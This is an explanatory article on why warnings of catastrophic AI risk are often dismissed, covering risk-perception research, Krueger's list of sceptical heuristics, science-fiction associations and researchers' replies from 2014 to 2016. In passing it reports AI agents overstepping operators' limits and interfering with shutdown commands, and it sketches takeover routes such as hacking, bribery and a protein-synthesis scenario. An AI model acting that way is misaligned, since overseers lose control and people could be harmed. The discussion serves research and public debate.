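# Why warnings of AI risk are often judged unserious

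## What is being judged, and how people judge what they cannot check

The AI risk claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its best-known short version is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. It called for the world to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. The signatories included the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Many people reject the claim before looking at any argument for it, and some accept it just as fast. Both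 groups are making a credibility judgement, which is a decision about whether the claim deserves serious consideration, made before or instead of estimating how probable it is.

Present harms are the damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as biased decisions, fraud or lost jobs. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) similarly separates the harms people have seen (privacy harms, unfair outcomes and over-reliance) from "rogue AI", which they had yet to see as of April 2026. That line can move from one month to the next, but it marks a real difference in evidence. Someone who doubts that a hiring program discriminates can ask for its decisions and count them, but there is nothing comparable to ask for when the doubt is about whether a future system could disempower humanity.

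In deliberate misuse, a person does the harm and AI is the tool. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists weapons and cyberattacks separately from dangerous capabilities among its 24 risks. The categories overlap somewhat, because misuse on a large enough scale, such as an engineered pandemic, would also be a catastrophe for humanity caused with AI. But a listener can accept that danger without believing that a machine could act against the people who run it. An unintended catastrophe is the part of the AI risk claim that listeners find hardest to categorize.

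### Three questions and one respondent

A claim about AI risk raises three separate questions: whether it is worth considering, how probable it is, and how high a priority it should have. People often answer one of these when asked another.

Agnes, a hypothetical respondent, designs bridges. She thinks the claim is worth considering because she has read two long arguments for it without finding a mistake, and because people in her trade check for failures that have never happened. When asked for her p(doom), the field's term for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, she says 1% by 2100. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths, so she agrees that governments should make the danger a priority alongside pandemics. But she would spend her city's next million on the flood wall, because she knows what a flood wall does and has no idea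 what would reduce her 1% to 0.5%.

A pollster would class Agnes as a sceptic if the only question were about the probability, but as worried if the only question were about global priorities. She might still have written 1%, just to fill in the form, if she had never read the arguments and thought the subject silly.

The 2023 sentence addresses only priority and gives no probability. The priority people give a danger can also differ from how severe they think it is, even among specialists. When the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* chose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity. Part of that gap may come from differences in who answered, since experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list. The Oregon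 Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project on public views of human extinction, also treats perceived risk and the need for action as separate measures. Its planners allow for people who are indifferent to extinction, or even positive about it, and such people could consider extinction highly probable but give it no priority.

### Cues from the message and cues from the source

Hardly anyone can test the AI risk claim. Specialists cannot run the decisive experiment, and most other people lack the time or training to follow the technical argument. They instead judge the claim by cues from the message or the messenger.

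Listeners can judge a warning by how familiar or concrete it seems. A warning about fraud resembles things they have met, while one about machines taking control resembles films. According to the University of Zurich's summary of experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, respondents clearly distinguished abstract scenarios from tangible problems and took the tangible problems particularly seriously. A listener who relies on such cues may form a dismissal heuristic, a rule of thumb that rejects claims on surface features, such as sounding like science fiction. This saves a great deal of time and is usually right, since most strange claims are false, but it also rejects the strange claims that are true. Familiar and concrete messages can instead be taken too seriously, because a few vivid cases can set off a moral panic, a wave of public alarm about a supposed threat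 to society that is out of proportion to the evidence.

People judge a source by its expertise, its motives and whether experts agree, and each of these is harder to assess for AI risk than in most disputes. People who build AI systems learn how they work, but have no record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, because none have happened. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, but only on short-term questions.

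The company heads who signed the 2023 sentence could lose from strict regulation, so their warning seems to go against their own interest. But they could also gain if investors conclude that the product must be immensely powerful. Critics call warnings that help the seller in this way "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts and spreads a company's claims about the power of its product. Listeners can therefore take the same signature as a sign of sincerity or as salesmanship without having looked at the argument.

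Figures on expert agreement are easy to misread. In the study of 272 experts, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, more than named any other risk, and 21.6% named dangerous capabilities. Each expert could name only three of 24 risks, so random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, and the roughly four in five who did not name dangerous capabilities may still be troubled by them. The question also covered only five years, which leaves out most of the period that the AI risk claim is about.

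### Dread and the unknown

Psychologists have studied how people rate hazards they cannot measure since the 1970s. A risk analyst would ideally multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, but *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that accurate values for both are hard to obtain and that the result is hard to link to how people respond. The psychometric approach instead starts from people's own ratings. Its classic statement is Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science* and meant to help policymakers anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

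Participants receive a list of hazards and rate each one on a set of scales, commonly nine. The scales include whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and how well scientists understand it. Researchers average the ratings for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. In the classic studies, the scales formed two groups. The "dread" scales measure how uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal a hazard seems, and the "unknown" scales measure how new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood it seems. Researchers then plot each hazard on a map using its scores for the two groups.

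An AI catastrophe belongs in the corner of that map where both scales are highest. According to *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, people see events in that corner as highly threatening. It also notes that laypeople consider whether a hazard can be controlled and whether it threatens future generations, while experts concentrate on technical estimates of deaths. The psychometric approach therefore predicts that the prospect of an AI catastrophe will cause strong alarm, and that the lack of any precedent will add to it.

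Measurements on AI only partly fit this theory. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) was the only hazard to score high on both dread and the unknown, as the theory predicts. Yet the workers rated it among the two least risky of the seven, while malware and stolen identities came near the top. Across the seven hazards, perceived risk went with dread, but its link with the unknown was weak and sometimes absent. The workers were rating generative AI as a danger in digital life, so the result should not be extended to extinction. It does show that scoring high on both dread and the unknown is not enough to make people call something risky.

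Larger data sets also cast doubt on the "unknown" dimension. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI. The nine scales together predicted perceived risk well, accounting for about 82% of the differences in it. Most of that predictive power came from a single component close to dread, which correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The scales for novelty and unfamiliarity did not form a clean dimension of their own, and some of them grouped with dread instead. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports a similar problem in American ratings of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, where controllability and involuntary exposure split off into a third factor for half of the hazards.

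People tend to see technologies they find useful as safer, and technologies they find risky as less beneficial. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) calls this pattern consistent across many fields. In most versions of the AI risk claim, the same growth in ability makes AI both more useful and more dangerous, which conflicts with this tendency.

Psychometric studies are also limited because they measure how people feel about a hazard after someone has put it on a list. They reveal much less about how people come to see something as a credible hazard. One of the standard scales, in the wording Hussain and colleagues used, is "Is death from this risk immediate or delayed?" The question presupposes that the risk is deadly. A participant who considers an AI catastrophe absurd has no way to say so, and can only fill in the scales as if the hazard were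 real.

### What comes easily to mind

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes a mechanism that may come closer to that earlier step. People who use the availability heuristic judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter. But words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the consonants.

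The same thing happens with causes of death. Read the Sequences' *Availability* summarises a 1978 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. A likely reason is that people hear more about murders.

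People cannot recall examples of an event that has never occurred. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people instead try to imagine a scenario leading from the present to the event, and the harder this is, the less likely they judge the event to be. If no reasonable scenario comes to mind, they consider the event impossible or highly unlikely. Their experience limits what they can imagine. Tversky and Kahneman cited a study of flood plains in which managers seemed to concern themselves only with losses up to the size of those from the worst recent flood. Availability therefore predicts less alarm about an unprecedented catastrophe, whereas dread predicts more.

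Tversky and Kahneman remarked that a film about accidental nuclear war can make viewers think such a war more likely, at least for a time. There are many films about AI catastrophe, so availability can also increase belief in it. They also suggested that people consider only the simplest scenarios, in which most things stay the same, and that people in a conflict assume their opponent has less initiative and imagination than they do. They had chess and battlefields in mind, but if the habit carries over to AI, someone imagining a struggle with a capable machine will expect it to be rather passive and easy to beat.

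The predictions from dread and from availability may be compatible. Perhaps availability mostly determines whether a person accepts that a hazard is real, and dread then determines how strongly they respond to it. This would explain how one person can laugh at the claim of AI risk while another, no better informed, is deeply worried by it. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require a questionnaire that let people reject hazards they didn't think were real before rating the rest.

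### Past cases or the case at hand

People can also judge how likely an outcome is in an unprecedented case by looking at a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a clinician who wonders whether a patient who is tired of life will attempt suicide. The sound procedure is to find out how many similar patients made an attempt. But patients who did are easier to remember, so the clinician may think only of them and ask whether this patient resembles them. The clinician may then worry too much, because nearly all the remembered patients were depressed and so is this one, or too little, because this patient looks like none of them. Someone who runs through famous disasters and asks whether AI looks like one of them is taking the same shortcut.

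Counting past cases properly does not settle the matter either, because somebody has to decide which cases to count. Suppose a person lists 20 past alarms about new technologies, none of which ended in a catastrophe for humanity (the numbers are invented). That record does not make a catastrophe impossible in the next case. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an outcome in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has happened in n cases. The estimate here is 1/22, or about 4.5%. A looser definition of an alarm might expand the list to 200 and lower the estimate to 1/202, or about 0.5%, although nothing about AI has changed. The formula also assumes that the new case is like the old ones, which is what the two sides dispute. And no such list could include a human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

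The alternative is to reason from the details of the case, such as what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, and whether their makers can control them. Forecasters call this the inside view, and they call reasoning from a reference class the outside view. One often-cited detail is an AI model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. This approach can account for what is new about a case, which a count of old cases leaves out, but it can also lead to errors. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, is only about 33% likely as a whole, yet Tversky and Kahneman thought that one compelling scenario can be enough to make an event seem probable.

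Other errors make a danger seem smaller. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median guess was 512 when the sequence began with one and 2,250 when it began with eight; the answer is 40,320. People had worked out the first few steps and extrapolated too little from them. A similar error is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. If AI abilities grow in that way, which is in dispute, a person who extrapolates from the first few years will probably guess too low.

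## Rules of thumb that reject the claim at first hearing

In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), David Krueger listed eight rules of thumb that favour dismissing the claim that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, is not a sceptic himself. He later told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction was "more likely than not" unless governments changed course.

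Krueger wrote the list in the voice of a researcher who had seen little more than headlines, and conceded that this researcher might be right not to read further. Reading an argument takes time, and people who warn of an AI takeover can look like flat-earthers at first glance. Krueger thought researchers should hear out a well-made case from someone they respect, but he was unsure whether they should do the same after seeing a few headlines about Elon Musk.

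### Krueger's eight rules

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. By 2026 they could do long stretches of software work alone, and some had gone beyond the limits their operators set. These developments weaken some of Krueger's rules much more than others.

The appeal to personal experience has weakened the most. Krueger's imaginary researcher trains systems that are "dumb as doorknobs" and cannot believe their successors will outwit anyone. Hands-on experience is usually a better guide than speculation, but it covers only the systems a person has used. Vicsek and Pinter (*Envisioning AI futures*, 2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. Students in the first group often assumed AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, but that assumption had largely disappeared by 2024–25.

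The rule of dismissing dangers that seem too far off has weakened for the same reason. Waiting is sensible when nobody can say what a problem will look like, but researchers can now study agents that misbehave. It is still unclear whether those agents resemble the systems that might one day threaten humanity.

Krueger's sceptic also hears the warning only from outsiders such as Musk, Stephen Hawking and a talkative stranger on the bus. Ignoring amateurs works well in most technical fields, because they tend to repeat mistakes that specialists corrected long ago. But the belief that only outsiders give this warning was already false in 2019, as Krueger pointed out, and nobody could seriously maintain it after Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement. The events of 2025 and 2026 could therefore do little to weaken it further. A comment on Krueger's list quotes a much earlier warning that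 machines might bring either utopia or "the extermination of the human race".

A better objection is that the warnings lack a concrete threat model. An engineer who thinks a bridge will fall should be able to name the part that will fail. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* complains that writers on AI risk often just assert that a superior machine would win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of them, does describe a route. In his scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades someone to mix the results in a beaker, producing microscopic machines that kill everyone. *Set Sail For Fail?* sets aside nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and argues that a hostile system with great speed, memory and planning ability would still be dangerous. Such a system could start with hacking, bribery and impersonation. AI agents that overstep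 their limits make those first steps easier to believe, but they aren't evidence about the later steps from breaking into computers to defeating humanity.

People are also right to distrust beliefs that no observation could refute. One commenter on the list split this rule in two. The first part is that people do better work when they get quick feedback, which they cannot get on an event that happens once. This had kept the commenter out of the field for years. The second part is that people should trust only claims that someone has verified, which fails whenever they must act before the result is in. The commenter's example was a warning to put lamb's blood on the door tonight to spare one's child. A parent who waits to see whether it works has already decided against it. Researchers can now test smaller claims, such as whether an agent interferes with a command to shut it down. This partly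 answers the complaint about feedback, but they still cannot test the claim that AI will kill everyone.

Two rules of thumb have hardly weakened. One is that extreme predictions usually fail, because reality tends to be less dramatic than the forecast. The other is that people who predict doom from a new technology have usually been wrong. Some bold predictions about AI's capabilities have come true since 2019, which is a reason to be slower to rule out others, but no AI incident has come close to a catastrophe for humanity. *The technology bucket error* (2023) argues that technology is not one thing, so a run of beneficial inventions does not settle whether the next one will be beneficial. That is a good reason to judge AI separately, although past predictions of doom were still usually wrong.

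People who know the arguments about AI risk can still find these rules persuasive. One such reader wrote in a published comment that six of the eight were quite compelling, all except those about outsiders and science fiction, and that each of the six made them distinctly more sceptical. People can have such doubts and still work on the problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety, gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by acting against humans, even if the people then concerned with the long-term future did nothing more.

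Another commenter, who claimed to be one of the more senior safety researchers, found the list alienating because Krueger had written some of the rules as straw men. The criticism is fair for the rule about outsiders, because Krueger knew its premise was false. The other rules have respectable versions, but a reader who laughs at the crude wording may never look for them.

### The silliness heuristic

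When researchers at Cambridge announced plans to study threats to the human species, including AI, newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads and wrote of a "Terminator centre". Anders Sandberg, writing on Oxford University's blog Practical Ethics, attributed such coverage to a broader habit of ignoring whatever seems silly, which he called the silliness heuristic.

Sandberg distinguishes four forms of silliness. A claim is epistemically silly if it seems absurd, wildly improbable or without credible support. He thinks that people rarely work out the improbability, and that they mention the lack of experts mainly to end the conversation. A claim is practically silly if its truth would make no difference to the listener. It is socially silly if taking it seriously may make the listener look foolish or link them to people of low status. It is politically silly if it has few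 supporters, violates something sacred, or seems harmful to discuss.

Only the epistemic form bears on whether a claim is true, but the social form can determine whether experts investigate it. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. A listener who notices that few experts discuss the subject may wrongly conclude that they have considered the risk and dismissed it.

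Warnings of AI risk can also seem silly because of the images associated with them. Journalists use the Terminator because all their readers recognize it as a picture of failed automation, even when researchers have explained that they fear something quite different. Other outlets copy the story, and the next journalist learns about the subject from the pictures. Sandberg saw no easy remedy. A bland title such as "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" avoids ridicule but fails to attract attention. He thought it best to lead people slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, though this might take a lifetime in many cases.

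He proposed that the effort people spend on checking a claim should grow with its initial probability, its importance if true, and the work that checking could save later. If astronomers disagreed about whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would pay to find out, but hardly anyone would fund research on the danger from summoning demons. But someone can always make up for a tiny probability by describing a larger disaster. A commenter on the post considered a cut-off at a probability of 1 in 7 billion per year. Since about 7 billion people were alive at the time, even a danger that would kill everyone would cause less than one expected death a year if its probability were below that. This cut-off would presumably exclude demons, but anyone who also counts future generations would need a much lower one.

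### Death by science fiction

Krueger's sceptic believes that Hollywood invented the danger, and that screenwriters choose premises for entertainment. It is reasonable to distrust such a source, but film plots differ from the claim that researchers make. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that critics often attack the film version, in which a malevolent machine sends robots to gun people down, while serious authors emphasize an AI that is indifferent to humans. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarizes a talk in which Harris, a philosopher and neuroscientist, used ants to make this point. People do not hate ants, but they give them little thought when the ants are in the way.

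In the same TED talk, Harris said that people can enjoy a warning about AI instead of rejecting it. An audience would not enjoy a talk that convinced them their grandchildren would probably starve. "Death by science fiction, on the other hand, is fun," he said, according to a transcript. He admitted that he could not summon the appropriate emotion either. A listener can therefore enjoy the argument and accept all of it without doing anything about the risk.

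Others reject the claim because of the association alone. A commenter on *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* found the case for the danger fairly convincing and had no coherent argument against it, but the conclusion "just sounded silly". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person.) The commenter used to fall back on the story that people in the 1800s had expected electricity to raise the dead.

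Fiction comes to mind easily partly because there are few historical examples to think of instead. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner attributes the Terminator comparisons to the availability heuristic and is surprised only that people don't make them more often. Of the 60 students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed, 50 brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight denied that it had influenced them, though seven of those eight also brought it up unprompted. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* despite never having seen it.

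Two of the students called the films highly realistic and six called them entirely unrealistic, but most saw some truth in them, greatly exaggerated. They typically placed the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years in the future, so they could accept the possibility without worrying about it. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. Their interviews make this plausible but cannot establish it, because they did not test reactions to the same concern with and without the resemblance. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films. Some thought recent progress had made the films more believable, while others thought using AI had shown how exaggerated they were, so the new systems have weakened this rule for some people and strengthened it for others.

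Experiments have found only limited effects of fiction on opinion. On the site Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter report a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Asking half the sample about science fiction films before asking their opinions on the weapons had no significant effect overall either. People who had seen many such films were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first. But past viewing was not randomly assigned, so people who already distrust machines may simply watch more of these films. In another experiment, by Markus Appel and his co-authors, participants who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots than those who watched a control film. Neither experiment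 measured belief that AI could cause extinction, so the effect of *The Terminator* on that belief is largely unknown.

Another argument is that a science fiction origin should count against an idea. According to *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, people hear of an idea either because it is good or because it makes a good story, while bad ideas that make dull stories disappear. The ideas people hear from fiction are therefore worse on average than the others they hear. A commenter replied that if writers choose ideas for looking cool, and looking cool is unrelated to coming true, then appearing in fiction should change nobody's estimate. Both can be right, because the fictional idea is no worse than the average of all ideas, most of which nobody ever hears, but it is worse than the average idea that people do hear. Either way, the discount is modest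 and applies only to someone who knows nothing else about the idea.

### What a second good sign is worth

A person can also treat a warning's features as evidence and combine them with Bayes' theorem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 doom warnings is true, and that some feature, such as a leading expert's support, is 25 times as common among true warnings as among false ones. The feature raises the odds that a warning is true from 1:999 to 25:999, a probability of about 2.4%. The warning is still almost certainly false, so a busy person can sensibly ignore it.

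A second, independent feature of the same strength raises the odds to 625 to 999 and the probability to about 38%. "Independent" means that the first feature makes the second neither more nor less likely, both among true warnings and among false ones. If the second feature is the support of another expert who has merely read the first and trusts them, it adds almost nothing. If that support is still twice as common among true warnings as among false ones once the first expert's support is known, the odds rise to only 50 to 999, or about 4.8%.

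Real signs of credibility are seldom independent, because experts attend the same conferences, read the same books and hear one another's opinions. Public attention makes the overlap worse. *Position* (2024), a paper against unscientific claims about human-level AI, cites research which found that actual AI harms did not go viral on social media, but possible dangers did when someone with apparent authority voiced them, as Hawking did in 2014. A person who sees the warning in 50 places may therefore be seeing only Hawking's opinion repeated.

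It is hard to tell how many independent opinions a group of experts represents. The agreement of Krueger, Hinton and Bengio, for example, is worth more than one opinion but less than three. Krueger told the Canadian committee that he learned about deep learning, the method behind current AI, from Hinton's online lectures and then went to study under Bengio, which makes the three look like one school. But he also said that he was already worried when he arrived and found hardly anyone thinking about the problem, so he does not seem to have got the worry from his teachers.

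Reasons for disbelief can overlap, and counting each one in full then overstates the case against a claim. "Too extreme", "not testable", "too far off" and "straight out of science fiction" all partly reflect the fact that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. If each objection independently halved the odds, the four together would divide them by 16, but if they are all ways of noticing the same fact, they should halve the odds only once.

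### The record of failed prophecies

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is used in place of a record that nobody has compiled properly. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the critics' point that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but calls this only mild comfort.

Humanity's record of survival proves less than it seems to, partly because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction were either 1% or 50% per century. Humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second, so ten safe centuries seem to favour the lower risk by more than 900 to 1. But anyone alive to check would find ten safe centuries in both cases. If people reason only from what a survivor would see, the record does not distinguish between the two risks. How much of the evidence this removes is contested in probability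 theory.

This defence covers only prophecies that, if true, would have left nobody to record them. People have also predicted famines, collapses and revolutions that plenty of witnesses would have survived, and the defence gives no reason to discount those failures. A commenter on the "ridiculous" argument says that Marxist predictions of capitalism's collapse probably seemed strong and intuitive to the people who made them. Another replied that the predictions had always sounded vague. Failed arguments tend to look weak afterwards, so it is hard to know how convincing today's would have to be.

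A failed warning can also be right about a danger but wrong about when it will arrive. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini recalls a dinner at which OpenAI discussed the dangers of GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini, who attended for Google, thought OpenAI's caution was unreasonable, and GPT-2 did no damage. He now says he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to do harm. He credits those who argued that later tools of the same kind could do harm.

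The record is most useful as a reason to trust any single theory less. The same commenter who brought up Marxism guessed that Yudkowsky's account of AI progress, taken at face value, implies about a 99% chance of disaster. Allowing for the way theories fail, the commenter reduced this to 60%, made up of a 20% chance that the account is right and a 40% chance that it is wrong but disaster comes for some other reason. The commenter needed to defend the 40% more fully, because it assumes that disaster happens in half of the cases where the account is wrong.

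### Errors that produce belief

People can also come to believe in AI risk through bad reasoning. One former believer, trained in mathematics and computer science, described three errors that made the danger seem too certain. The first was about language. The term "self-driving car" leads people to imagine a car with intentions and judgement, whereas "pre-driven car" would describe the same car as a machine following its manufacturer's rules. After rewording sentences about AI in this way, the writer no longer found any argument for AI risk convincing.

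Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording has this power. They analysed the answers of 815 Americans, most of whom read several pages about AI in either humanlike or plain language. For example, one version of a passage mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, and the result for the last was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 read articles about severe dangers from AI, and afterwards had a worse opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about losing control of AI did not clearly change. A test of one sitting cannot rule out that years of exposure have an effect, but the results suggest that readers respond more to a text's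 claims than to its metaphors. Putting a warning in plain language also does not remove every danger, since a program that deletes a hospital's files does the same damage whether or not anyone says that it "wanted" to.

The second error was a wish for meaning. The writer already had interesting, respected and well-paid work, and a career spent saving humanity would add the only thing missing, cosmic significance. Motives can also lead people to dismiss the risk. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* gives the example of a hypothetical manager at a technology company who avoids the subject because his career and his wife's dream house depend on AI. Neither motive shows who is right, but both give people a reason to stop checking once they reach the answer they prefer.

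The third was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. People usually express probabilities as percentages, so 0.1% already feels tiny and a figure with 30 zeros after the decimal point seems absurd. Yet they readily use enormous powers of ten for the number of future lives at stake. Multiplying a probability like 0.1% by such a large number makes almost any effort to prevent extinction look worthwhile. The writer thought there was a good case, so far only in rough draft, that the chance of AI safety work being effective is below 10<sup>-50</sup>.

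This correction goes too far. The comment under Sandberg's post that proposed the cut-off also points out that a very small probability needs several independent arguments, because any one of them may contain a mistake. If each argument is 99.9% certain, it takes 17 independent arguments to get down to 10<sup>-50</sup>, and hardly any question about the future has that many on one side.

A ranking of dangers can also mislead people even when every estimate in it is reasonable. Suppose that ten dangers each seem 10% likely at first hearing. Researchers examine nine closely and find that eight are harmless and one is real but manageable. The tenth is too hard to study, so it stays at 10% and is now the most worrying on the list. Someone who sees only the final ranking will probably assume that researchers found something alarming, when the danger rose to the top only because nobody could investigate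 it.

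## "Overpopulation on Mars": how AI researchers answered the warnings of 2014 to 2016

AI researchers were best placed to investigate the danger, but by 2014 many of them considered it a disreputable subject. Some founders of their field had taken it more seriously. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

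Other researchers promised human-level machines within a generation. When the machines failed to appear, funders lost patience, and the field went through two slumps, known as "AI winters", in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. In *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023), an article for New Scientist, Krueger writes that by 2012 most researchers no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, because several waves of hype had come to nothing. They worked on specific tasks instead, such as driving.

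Before 2012, Krueger himself did not think he would live to see human-level AI. He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. Ten years in the field convinced him that the main reasons were cultural and historical, and that many researchers did not know the arguments. This is one insider's impression, and he now runs a nonprofit that works on such risks. But his explanation is plausible, because in a field that had lost money by overpromising, a warning that AI might become too powerful would have sounded like another boast.

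### Ng's reply

The warnings that revived the subject came mostly from outside the field. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on why a machine far cleverer than people could have terrible effects. Hawking and Musk gave public warnings the same year, and Bill Gates joined them in January 2015. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a blogger pointed out that Hawking, Musk and Gates had done no substantial work on AI, and turned to "actual AI researchers" for a better opinion. But Brookings recounts that Hawking gave his 2014 warning together with an AI researcher, Stuart Russell, who wrote the field's leading textbook.

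Andrew Ng gave the best-known answer. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015 he told Splinter, in an interview published as *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that colonists might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, and people might ask how anyone could fail to care, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference the next year, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

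The joke works because everyone agrees about Mars, but AI may differ from Mars in three respects. Overcrowding on Mars is a long way off, because nobody lives there. It would build up over generations and be easy to notice. A housing plan would be useless today, because nobody knows what a Martian city would look like.

### How far away the danger was

Ng had good reasons to think that the AI of 2015 was nowhere near human ability. He told his interviewer that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Ng added on the question-and-answer site Quora, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A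 Threat*, that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. The supply of labelled examples limited what supervised learning could do.

None of this supports an estimate of hundreds of years. In the same answer, Ng said that researchers hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, such as from unlabelled data, and that nobody could predict when it would come. If so, nobody could know that it was centuries away. Within a few years, developers were training language models mostly on unlabelled text.

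By September 2023, Ng thought AGI was still decades away but that AI smarter than any human might appear within our lifetimes, according to Taiwan News' *【AI大師論壇】「Google大腦」之父吳恩達* (2023). He still called the risk of extinction exaggerated, now arguing that people have plenty of experience controlling things more powerful than themselves. His forecast had shrunk from centuries to decades without changing his conclusion, so the conclusion probably never depended only on how far away AGI was.

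Some researchers went further and doubted that superhuman AI was possible. Russell wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that he was surprised to find this claim in a major report by the AI100 project, which studies AI's long-term effects. The claim is an odd reassurance from a field that had long pursued human-level intelligence.

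Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a survey. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's scientific society, sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for significant contributions that usually span at least ten years. The anonymous survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked one question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

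| Answer | Share | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review, and the headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had not mentioned a threat in his question, but he described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so counted anyone who gave a later date as unworried.

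The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They revealed that Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had therefore counted one of the most prominent worried researchers as evidence that researchers were not worried. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

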